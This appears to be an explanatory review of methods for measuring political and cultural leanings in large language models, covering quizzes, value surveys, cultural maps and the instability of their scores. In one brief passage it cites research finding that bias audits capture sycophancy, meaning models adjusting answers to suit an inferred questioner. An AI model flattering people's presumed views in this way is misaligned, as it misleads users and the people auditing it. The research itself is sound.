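# Measuring multiple overlapping cultural and ideological tendencies in large language models

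## What it means for a model to have several tendencies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People ask them about abortion, taxes and God as well as recipes and code. A single label such as "left-leaning" or "Western" may be too simple to describe a model's tendencies, although researchers have given models many political questionnaires and accounts of the results often use one. The same model can side with the left on healthcare and the right on policing, and its answers can change with the language or the task. Pollsters and political scientists wrote most of the questionnaires for people, and researchers disagree about how much of this mixture comes from the models and how much from the questionnaires.

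The label dates from work published in 2023 and 2024. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy respondents than untuned models were. Other researchers used the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that gives one economic and one social score. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) counted 12 articles that had used it on language models by February 2024. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) used a longer list of quizzes, including the Eysenck and Nolan tests. Models usually scored as left on economics and libertarian on social questions. Cross-national comparisons from the same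 period found that models' default answers were closest to opinion in the United States and parts of Europe, which is why the label includes "Western". Even then, the label did not quite fit. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that generally liberal models expressed conservative views on religion.

### Tendency, belief and bias

A tendency is a repeatable pattern in the positions a model expresses. This definition leaves open whether the model believes anything. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, defend it by analogy. Political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from roll-call votes and a judge's from decisions, without observing the beliefs of either. The paper acknowledges that the analogy is limited. Legislators have reputations and party ties that push them towards coherence, whereas any coherence in a model is a by-product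 of its training. A model also has no single setting in which it shows its "real" position, because its answers vary with the role and instructions it receives. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treat their own scores as outputs that depend on context.

That context reaches the model through the prompt, the text it receives before answering. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how this works. At zero, the software nearly always takes the likeliest word. At higher settings, less likely words are chosen more often, so the same question can get "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next. Researchers handle this variation in different ways. Aldahoul and colleagues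 set the temperature to zero. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, sampled 30 answers to every prompt and checked whether the majority answer was statistically significant. Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer options directly instead of sampling.

The version of the model being tested also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers train it further, on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most people use. Instruction-tuned models sometimes decline to take a position, so researchers need a separate rule for scoring refusals. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the opinion scores and reported them separately. Aldahoul and colleagues counted a refusal as a change when they checked whether rewording a prompt changed the answers.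 This was reasonable because several models that answered readily when told to pretend to be a voter refused when the prompt addressed them as a language model.

Much of this literature uses the term "political bias". *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) defines bias as systematic misrepresentation or factual distortion that favours certain groups or ideas. This definition works where there is a fact to distort, but not for questions that no fact settles, such as the right level of income tax. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only descriptively, for systematic tendencies in output. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid it because a statistical bias is a gap between an estimate and the truth, and political neutrality has no agreed definition that could stand in for the truth.

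A tendency is a lean only relative to a reference point, and changing the reference point can reverse the lean's direction. Aldahoul and colleagues use a scale on which the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1. The median American voter scores about 0.30, so a model at 0.40 is to the right of the median voter but to the left of the midpoint between the parties.

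The zero point of a political quiz may not be neutral either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found the Political Compass items so unbalanced that a neutral or mildly agreeable respondent would score slightly to the right. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no reference point could be fully neutral, since even inaction favours someone. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a practical substitute, in which the best answer to a contested question wins as much approval as possible from both sides, in equal measure. By that standard, with 7,434 American raters, the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick leaned liberal on average, while those of Grok 4.1 did not. On a few issues, most of the models' default answers leaned conservative.

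### The axes

An axis is a scale between two opposed positions. The economic axis, which covers markets, redistribution and the role of the state, is the least problematic. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places free markets, private ownership and deregulation at the right-hand end of this axis.

Social questions are harder because two different scales are called "social". Liberty against authority concerns how far the state or the community may direct personal conduct. Cultural progressivism concerns whether inherited norms about family, gender, religion and nation should change. A person's position on one doesn't determine their position on the other, since someone may think drug use is shameful and still want the police to leave users alone. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) scores liberty–authority and progress–tradition separately.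 The Political Compass combines them. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), 43 of its items count toward one social axis that mixes authority, individual freedom and social norms, and 18 count toward the economic axis. European party research also combines the two scales, and *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places models alongside real parties in a space of this kind, taken from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey.

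Two further axes come from cross-national research on values and make up the Inglehart–Welzel map. The traditional versus secular axis measures how much weight people give to religion, family duty and national pride. The survival versus self-expression axis runs from an emphasis on physical and economic security to an emphasis on tolerance, participation and personal choice.

The last axis runs from democratic to authoritarian. It concerns how rulers gain power and what checks them, with free elections, civil liberties and institutional limits at one end and concentrated authority at the other. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) points out that left–right research, which concerns what a government should do, takes a democratic framework for granted. A model could favour high taxes and strict drug laws and still support free elections. Test questions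 don't always separate this axis from the others, though. The F-scale of 1950, one of the study's instruments, includes a statement that obedience is among the most important virtues for children to learn, and a cultural traditionalist might well agree with it without wanting a dictator. The study's other measures, which use questions about named world leaders and national role models, avoid that overlap.

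### Averages and profiles

A profile lists a model's scores on several axes or issues separately. Averaging them can lose the information that matters most, as three invented models show. Scores run from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| | Taxes | Healthcare | Policing | Immigration | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −8 | −6 | +6 | +8 | 0 | 50 |
| Model B | +8 | +6 | −6 | −8 | 0 | 50 |
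| Model C | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

All three have the same average. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes C from the other two but is the same for A and B, even though they differ on everything. Correlation distinguishes A from B because it measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, from +1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). The correlation between A and B is −1.

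Models can have similar net leans but different mixes of answers. Aldahoul and colleagues had three judge models classify answers to 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. The net liberal lean (the liberal share minus the conservative share) was 6.3 percentage points for the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers and 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast's. But the judges classified 80.8% of the GPT answers as neutral and 6.5% as conservative, compared with 66.2% and 13.4% of Grok's. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

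Political scientists encountered this problem earlier, with voters. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, distinguish three kinds of people who land in the middle of a left–right scale. Some hold centrist views. For example, they oppose both raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. Others have no views or are inattentive, and answer as if at random. The rest hold strong views that offset each other, like models A and B.

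A language model can be moderate in any of these ways, including by having no views at all. The base version of Mistral Nemo, which Aldahoul and colleagues dropped from their comparison, answered "support" to every policy item when that option came first and "oppose" to every item when the order was reversed. Averaging the two runs would place the model exactly at the center.

Researchers still dispute how many voters belong to each kind. Fowler and colleagues concluded that most apparent moderates are centrists. In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) objected that the statistical model behind this result allows ideological voters to fall anywhere along a line but groups all voters with offsetting views around a single point. More people will fall near a line than near a point, whatever they think. The same objection applies to language models, because a method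 that measures only one dimension will tend to classify mixed profiles as "moderate".

Variance is even less informative when the questions are yes-or-no. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each survey answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and used the variance of a model's answers to measure its inconsistency. With these codes, the variance always equals one minus the square of the mean, so it adds no information beyond the share of conservative answers. Their models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans at 0.61. A model with that variance gives roughly 82% of its answers on one side. Only the profile would show whether the other 18% are scattered or all concern policing.

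### Three hypotheses

An instrument is reliable to the extent that repeated measurements give the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy are reliable but not valid.

According to the single-tendency hypothesis, a model has one underlying lean, which the various tests all measure. If so, a model further left than its rivals on taxes should also be further left on religion and policing. Principal component analysis provides another test. The first component is the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation among respondents. The second is the sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. One underlying lean should produce one large component and many small ones. When Aldahoul and colleagues ran the analysis on 46 policy questions, the first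 component explained 32% of the variation. But the data covered 60,000 voters and only 41 models, so that figure describes American voters and is almost no evidence of how models are organised.

A better test of the hypothesis is to change one part of a model's politics and see whether the rest changes too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes close to this test. GPT-4.1 started at −8.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −8.10 on the social axis, both of which run from −10 to +10. Further training on left-coded data strengthened this left-libertarian lean, while right-coded data erased or reversed it. These results are consistent with a single lean, but also with two separate leans if the data carried cues about both.

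The several-tendencies hypothesis holds that a model's positions are repeatable within an issue or axis but only loosely related across them. Two tests of a model's economic views should then agree, but its economic score should poorly predict its views on other issues, such as authority. Ceron and colleagues similarly distinguish between having a reliable stance on single policies and being consistent enough across policies to have a worldview. A model may do the first without the second. The larger models they tested, of the GPT-3.5 generation, showed this pattern, taking left-wing stances on the environment and welfare and right-wing ones on law and order.

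Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three questionnaires to 26 models and found that the economic scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The social score of the Political Compass correlated at 0.72 with another quiz's measure of progressivism but at only 0.03 with its measure of authority. This fits poorly with the idea that a model has a single political lean. It also casts doubt on the validity of the compass, whose social axis seems to measure something other than authority when language models take the test.

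According to the artefact hypothesis, much of the pattern comes from the instruments. It predicts that scores will change with the wording, the order of the options or the apparent identity of the person asking, and that ratings and free text will disagree. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gives the most specific version, in which a single audit score mixes the model's own disposition, its accommodation to whoever seems to be asking, and the slant of the test items.

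Pure noise is a less likely explanation, at least for the large scores. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculated how much Political Compass scores would vary if a respondent picked options at random. The variances were 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Chance could therefore easily account for a one-point gap between two models, but it is very unlikely to produce a score as large as GPT-4.1's.

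Two findings about prompt wording can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that sampling settings barely moved the scores but that the phrasing of the prompt could change them significantly. Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten phrasings on seven models and attributed less than 2% of the variance to phrasing and over 90% to which model was answering. Phrasing's share of the variance depends on how much the models differ from one another. If their scores are spread over ten points, a one-point effect of wording accounts for little of the variance, but it could still reverse the order of two models half a point apart. The ten phrasings also changed only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves.

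The hypotheses are not mutually exclusive, and a given score may reflect some of each. High reliability does not rule out an artefact either, because a model that agrees with every statement regardless of its content will get the same score every time.

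## Questionnaires used to place models on political and cultural axes

Testing any of these hypotheses requires scores, and every score depends on which questions to ask, which answers to allow and how to add them up. Most studies of language models take these choices from a few existing questionnaires. Some are political quizzes from the web, and others come from research that surveyed people to compare values across countries.

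### Political quizzes

In the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, the respondent picks a level of agreement with each statement, and the quiz's website converts the answers into a position on each axis. The Political Compass allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, so a respondent with no view still has to choose a side. Its website does not publish the scoring formula, so researchers usually submit a model's answers there and record the two scores.

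SapplyValues has 46 statements and allows a neutral answer. It has three axes: economic, authority against liberty, and progressive against conservative culture. 8Values has 70 statements and four axes: equality against markets, internationalism against nation, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. Its scores are percentages, with 50 as the midpoint.

Sakhawat and colleagues gave these three questionnaires to 26 models, all dating from late 2025 or earlier. They showed the models each statement and told them to answer with a short code, such as "SA" for "strongly agree", without explanation. Each model took each questionnaire ten times. For the two questionnaires with a neutral option, they told models to use it only for statements they could not reasonably evaluate. By discouraging neutral answers, that instruction probably pushed some scores away from the center.

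On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant, the exception being Cohere's Command R, at +0.58 on the social axis. But on SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 fell on the authority side, mostly by a point or two. GPT-5 could be described as libertarian or authoritarian depending on the quiz. It scored −6.07 on the compass's social axis (strongly libertarian), +1.67 on SapplyValues' authority axis (mildly authoritarian), and 63% for liberty on 8Values.

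*The Political Preferences of LLMs*, an earlier and broader study of this kind, is now mostly of historical interest. In December 2023 and January 2024, David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, with each model taking each test ten times. GPT-3.5-turbo matched each reply to one of the allowed answers, and its matches agreed with Rozado's own in 93% of a sample of 119 replies. When a model gave no usable answer, the software repeated the question up to ten times. GPT-4's replies were invalid a third of the time, mostly because it declined to take a position, so its scores include answers it gave only after the question was repeated.

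Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 models. They averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social axis, and most of the other tests also placed them left of center. The Nolan Test, however, classified most of them as centrist. Rozado also tested five base models, but 42% of their replies were invalid and he treated those results as inconclusive.

### Hofstede's dimensions and CDEval

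The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (acceptance of hierarchy), individualism versus collectivism, "masculinity" (a preference for competition and achievement over cooperation and care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. He developed the original dimensions from surveys of IBM employees, and many of the questions still concern jobs and bosses.

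The current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has 24 questions about values and six about the respondent, mostly on five-point scales. Four questions feed each dimension. *Calibrated to Whom* (2026) sets out the formulas, of which the one for power distance is typical:

$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_7 - m_2) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

Here $m_7$ is a group's average answer to question 7, and so on. C is a constant that the researcher chooses, usually to bring the scores into a range of about 0 to 100. A score therefore means little by itself, and only differences between groups scored with the same constant are informative.

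The weights are large for a five-point scale. If a model's average answer to question 7 rises by one point, its power distance score rises by 35, which is nearly two-thirds of the gap between Hofstede's published scores for Saudi Arabia (95) and the United States (40). The human reference scores are also uncertain. *Calibrated to Whom* compares Hofstede's Saudi profile with one from a separate 2021 survey, where power distance is 72 instead of 95 and indulgence is 14 instead of 52, so a model could match one Saudi profile well and the other badly.

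Hofstede's manual also calls for at least 20 respondents per group, because the questionnaire describes groups, not individuals. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) met this requirement by collecting 20 completed questionnaires from each model under each condition. But 20 runs of one model are not much like 20 people, because their answers vary through sampling rather than differences in life experience. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that on 10 of the 24 questions, the average answers varied by less than 1.05 points across all the models and cultures it tested. Most of the difference on each dimension came from one or two questions, so a model's "individualism" score might depend largely on its answer to a question about job security, for example.

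Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *CDEval*, kept Hofstede's dimensions but replaced the questions, partly because they considered 24 items too few for comparing models. GPT-4 wrote short scenarios with two options, one for each pole of a dimension, and the researchers checked them by hand. The final set has 2,953 questions in seven domains, including family, work and health. Each model saw every question in six versions (three phrasings, with the options in either order) and answered each version several times. Its score on a question is the share of answers at one pole:

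$$\hat{P} = \sum_{t} w_t \cdot \frac{\text{answers at the target pole in version } t}{\text{runs of version } t}$$

The weights $w_t$ reduce the influence of phrasings that produced unstable answers. On the power distance questions, a score of 0.24 means the model chose the more hierarchical option about a quarter of the time.

The 17 models in the 2023 study mostly leaned towards low power distance, cooperation, long-term planning and indulgence, and stayed near the middle on individualism and uncertainty avoidance. Some of GPT-4's averages near the middle concealed differences between domains. It averaged 0.40 on uncertainty avoidance, but scored 0.27 on family questions and 0.59 on health and wellness questions. Its individualism score was 0.44 at work and 0.63 in the arts. This looks like good evidence that a tendency can vary by issue even within one axis, but GPT-4 wrote different scenarios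 for each domain, and the cautious option may have sounded more sensible in the health questions.

### Schwartz's ten values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a ring, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate values as guiding principles in their lives. The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person in a sentence or two and asks how similar the respondent is to that person.

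In both cases, the usual scoring averages the items for each value and then subtracts the respondent's average across all items, so a respondent who rates everything as very important does not score high on every value. A positive score on power means that power matters more to this respondent than most other values do. It does not mean that power matters more to this respondent than to other people.

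Researchers can also estimate Schwartz values from a survey that Schwartz did not design, by assigning its items to the ten values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values*, did this with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values, and placed 106 models in the same ten-dimensional space. They put 150,000 queries to each model across 625 scenarios and treated its answers as a distribution instead of a single point. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484, on a measure that accounts for both averages and spreads). Differences in averages accounted for about 92% of the gap between models and people.

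Assigning items to values requires judgment. Wanting children to learn obedience, for example, could count towards conformity, tradition or both. A wrong assignment would affect people and models alike, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them. A more serious concern is that the people filled in a survey while the models responded to designed scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

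### The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map

Researchers most often compare models with countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whose two axes the previous section described. The map uses ten items from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, with five counting mainly towards each axis. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same split.

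| Item | Possible answers | Main axis |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all) | Survival / self-expression |
| Trust in people | Most can be trusted, or need to be careful | Survival / self-expression |
| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Survival / self-expression |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Survival / self-expression |
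| National goals | Two of four, such as order or free speech | Survival / self-expression |
| Importance of God | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | Traditional / secular |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Traditional / secular |
| National pride | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all) | Traditional / secular |
| More respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad | Traditional / secular |
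| Qualities to teach children | Up to five from a list, such as obedience or independence | Traditional / secular |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, developed the procedure that most later studies copy. They began with 393,536 responses from people in 112 countries between 2005 and 2022. They standardised each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale and a two-option question could count on the same footing. Principal component analysis then gave each item a weight on each of two components. The researchers rotated these components so that each item counted mainly towards one of them. Finally, they rescaled the results to the coordinates of the published map. For an answer $a_i$ to item $i$, the steps are:

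$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad PC_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_{ji} z_i$$

$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

Higher x means more self-expression, and higher y means more secular values. A country's position is averaged over its respondents within each survey year, then across years. Missing data ruled out five countries, which left 107.

The same calculation places a model on the map as if it were one more respondent, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the human data. When Nguyen and Ahmad tested GPT-4o in May 2026 for *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), it consistently answered 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. Suppose, in round numbers, that the human average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3. The standardised answer is then (10 − 4) / 3 = 2. If the item's weight on the first component is 0.3,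 this answer adds 0.6 to the component, or about 1.1 units on the map. The other nine answers contribute in the same way. GPT-4o's published position implies component scores of about 1.81 and 0.12. The first happens to equal the scaling factor, so x = 1.81 × 1.81 + 0.38 = 3.66, and y = 1.61 × 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.18.

Small changes in the procedure alter a model's coordinates. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised answers against the averages of 88 countries rather than individual responses. Country averages vary less than individual responses, so an answer of 10 counts as more extreme and can place a model further from the centre. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) drops the principal components and gives equal weight to each standardised item on an axis.

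Another problem is that a model answers like a single person but is compared with country averages. The two components capture only 39% of the variation among individuals, compared with more than 70% among countries. Averaging also draws countries towards the middle of the map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) generated tens of thousands of fictional people and found that they covered far more of the map than countries do. So a model could fall outside the range of countries and still be within the range of ordinary human opinion.

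### Where the models land

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They set the temperature to zero and told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. They repeated this with nine similar descriptions and averaged the positions for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

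All five GPT models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models' positions varied much less on the survival versus self-expression axis, where they were consistently on the self-expression side, than on the traditional versus secular axis. On that second axis, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. The usual summary, that GPT models have Western values, therefore fits the results on self-expression better than those on secularism.

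Newer studies of other developers' models found similar results. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, and found all five close together, well towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models, including four from Chinese developers, and every model they could place was on the self-expression side. On the traditional–secular axis, those models ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B. The most recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was nearest the middle of the map, at (1.28, 0.39). The exact positions deserve little weight because changing the prompt's tone could move a model by up to 2.4 units.

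### Why scores do not convert between frameworks

A Political Compass score can't be converted into a position on the cultural map or a Hofstede score, for several reasons. One is that their zero points differ. Zero on the Political Compass is a midpoint that the quiz's makers chose. On the cultural map, a person who gave the average answer to every question would sit at (0.38, −0.01). Hofstede's zero depends on a constant the researcher chooses, and a Schwartz score of zero is the respondent's own average.

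In CDEval, Wang and colleagues compared models with countries by multiplying Hofstede's country scores by 0.01. The American power distance score of 40 became 0.40, which they set beside the share of hierarchical options that a model chose. This conversion is flawed because Hofstede's score is a weighted sum of differences plus a constant, not the percentage of the time that Americans choose the hierarchical option. The study's finding that GPT-3.5 is more similar to the United States than to Germany or China depends on treating the two kinds of number as equivalent.

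Even two scales for nominally the same thing can rank models differently. These are average economic scores from Sakhawat and colleagues:

| Model | Political Compass (lower = further left) | SapplyValues (lower = further left) | 8Values (higher = further left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | −2.00 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −5.93 | −4.87 | 73.6 |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 | +1.50 | 47.8 |

GPT-5-mini is well to the left of GPT-5 on SapplyValues but slightly to its right on 8Values. The 8Values gap is small, but it is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not just variation between runs. Stretching or shifting one quiz's scale cannot reproduce this reversal. Economic scores correlate strongly across quizzes, so one quiz is a reasonable guide to another for models that are far apart, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, but a poor guide for models that are close together.

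Standardizing scores partly solves the problem of comparing results across tests. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) converted the results of three political tests and three analyses of generated text into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each model is from the sample average, and combined them into one ranking. All the ordinary chat models were left of center, with Grok and a small Gemma model among the least left-leaning. But z-scores only compare models with one another, so adding a few very different models would change every model's score. Rozado also acknowledged that a different set of methods might have produced a markedly different ranking.

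### What a human questionnaire loses when a model answers it

Some items, such as those about national pride or signing petitions, assume a life that a model doesn't have. Tao and colleagues worked around this by asking models to answer as an average human being, and *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". Models answer more often with these wordings, but their answers are ambiguous. GPT-4o's position near Finland could be a mistaken estimate of the average human's answers, which should fall near the middle of the map, or it could reflect a tendency of the model's own, and the score alone doesn't show which.

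The axes also depend on patterns in human answers. Happiness, trust and tolerance of homosexuality count towards the same axis because they tend to go together across societies, plausibly because economic security encourages all three. There is no obvious reason for them to go together in a language model. The formula will still produce a coordinate, even if a high score comes entirely from tolerance and the model's answers on trust would lower it. Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that an item measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Without it, the groups' scores aren't comparable. *Faithful or evasive*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official Chinese texts, repeats warnings from earlier work against applying human scales to AI without checking for it. Tao and colleagues point out that human answers to the World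 Values Survey correlate with some real-world behavior, but this doesn't show that a model's answers predict what it will do in other tasks.

Sakhawat and colleagues warn that their three quizzes draw on Western political philosophy and may miss differences that matter elsewhere, such as those between collectivist and individualist strands of East Asian political thought. The cultural map has a better claim to global coverage because its data come from over 100 countries, but it is tied to a theory of where societies are heading. The World Values Survey's own account of the map describes movement towards secular and self-expressive values as "an emancipatory moral progression". Researchers can use the coordinates without accepting that view, but the theory makes it easy to read a model's position on the map as a judgement of how good its values are.

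Some models can't be placed on the map because they refuse to answer certain questions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. The researchers left both models off the map but, to illustrate, filled in AceGPT's missing answer with a neutral value. This placed it nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby.

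## Whether the questionnaires give repeatable and meaningful scores

When a model declines a question, its score is incomplete, so researchers have often pressed models to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, showed that without this pressure, models often pick no option. In January 2024, the researchers gave the 62 Political Compass statements to ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with the four answer options but no instruction to pick one. Three of the four GPT versions never picked one, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that picked no option and found that 6% were refusals and 63% argued for both sides, which is a kind of position, but one the Political Compass cannot score.

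They then tried stronger instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose an answer. GPT-3.5 mostly complied and GPT-4 almost never did. A score that depends on such an instruction describes how a model answers under conditions few real users would create.

### Changing the wording and the answer format

Slight rewording also changed the scores of models that answered readily. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view", and tried them on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to zero, so the differences came from the wording, not sampling. When they asked Mistral how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from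 −5.2 to −3.5. GPT-3.5 also moved roughly three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's chart for the 2020 US election.

The first model contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and the second on 23, agreeing under one wording and disagreeing under another. Still, both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt a model's precise coordinates but only weak reason to doubt its quadrant. Kamal and colleagues later found the same sensitivity on 8Values. The prompt had a significant effect on every axis for every model they tested, while the sampling settings had no significant effect.

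*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether models' cultural scores stay steady when the answer format changes. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The questions stayed the same, but the study reversed the order of the options, which ran from "very important" to "not at all important", and varied whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher who listed the options in the opposite order might therefore have matched the same model with a different country.

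The researchers also ran an indirect test, in which GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters in pairs, for example one in an individualist tone and one in a collectivist tone. The models then rated the applicants. When the models had to give reasons before rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of Hofstede's six dimensions, most of all on long-term orientation. Preferences on power distance hardly changed under any of the variations the researchers tried, so some dimensions may be easier to measure than others.

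Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced it to favour one group or the other. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in the same way, but also tested what happened when GPT-4o could give a neutral answer. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. This weakens the claim that the forced choices revealed a settled ranking of lives, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on questions like this, and a model with a real preference could still choose the midpoint every time.

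### Noise compared with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on this instability in their 12-model study of the cultural map. They asked each of the ten map questions in 30 versions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) with three tones. One tone was neutral, one was friendly, and one, which they call combative, told the model to answer "directly and decisively". They also repeated a single version ten times to measure variation from sampling. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

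$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten repeats, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is their standard deviation across the 30 versions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. GPT-4o-mini's answers about national pride, on a four-point scale, had standard deviations of 0.32 across repeats and 0.51 across versions, while the models' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.70. The ratio is (0.32 + 0.51) / 0.70, or about 1.2, so on this measure GPT-4o-mini's answers vary more than the models' average answers do.

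The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that had one. Refusals left another three pairs without a ratio. Yi-6B exceeded 1 on nine of the ten questions, GPT-4o on six, GPT-4o-mini on two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one and Qwen2.5-3B on none. Neither size nor developer predicts very well how often a model exceeds 1. Claude's figures are lower bounds, because Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed and recorded its sampling noise as zero.

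The 42% figure applies only when a researcher asks one question once. A model's average over 30 prompts is much steadier than any one answer, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. The threshold is also strict, because the formula adds the two kinds of noise as if they always reinforced each other. If they are independent, researchers usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride to 0.86, below the threshold.

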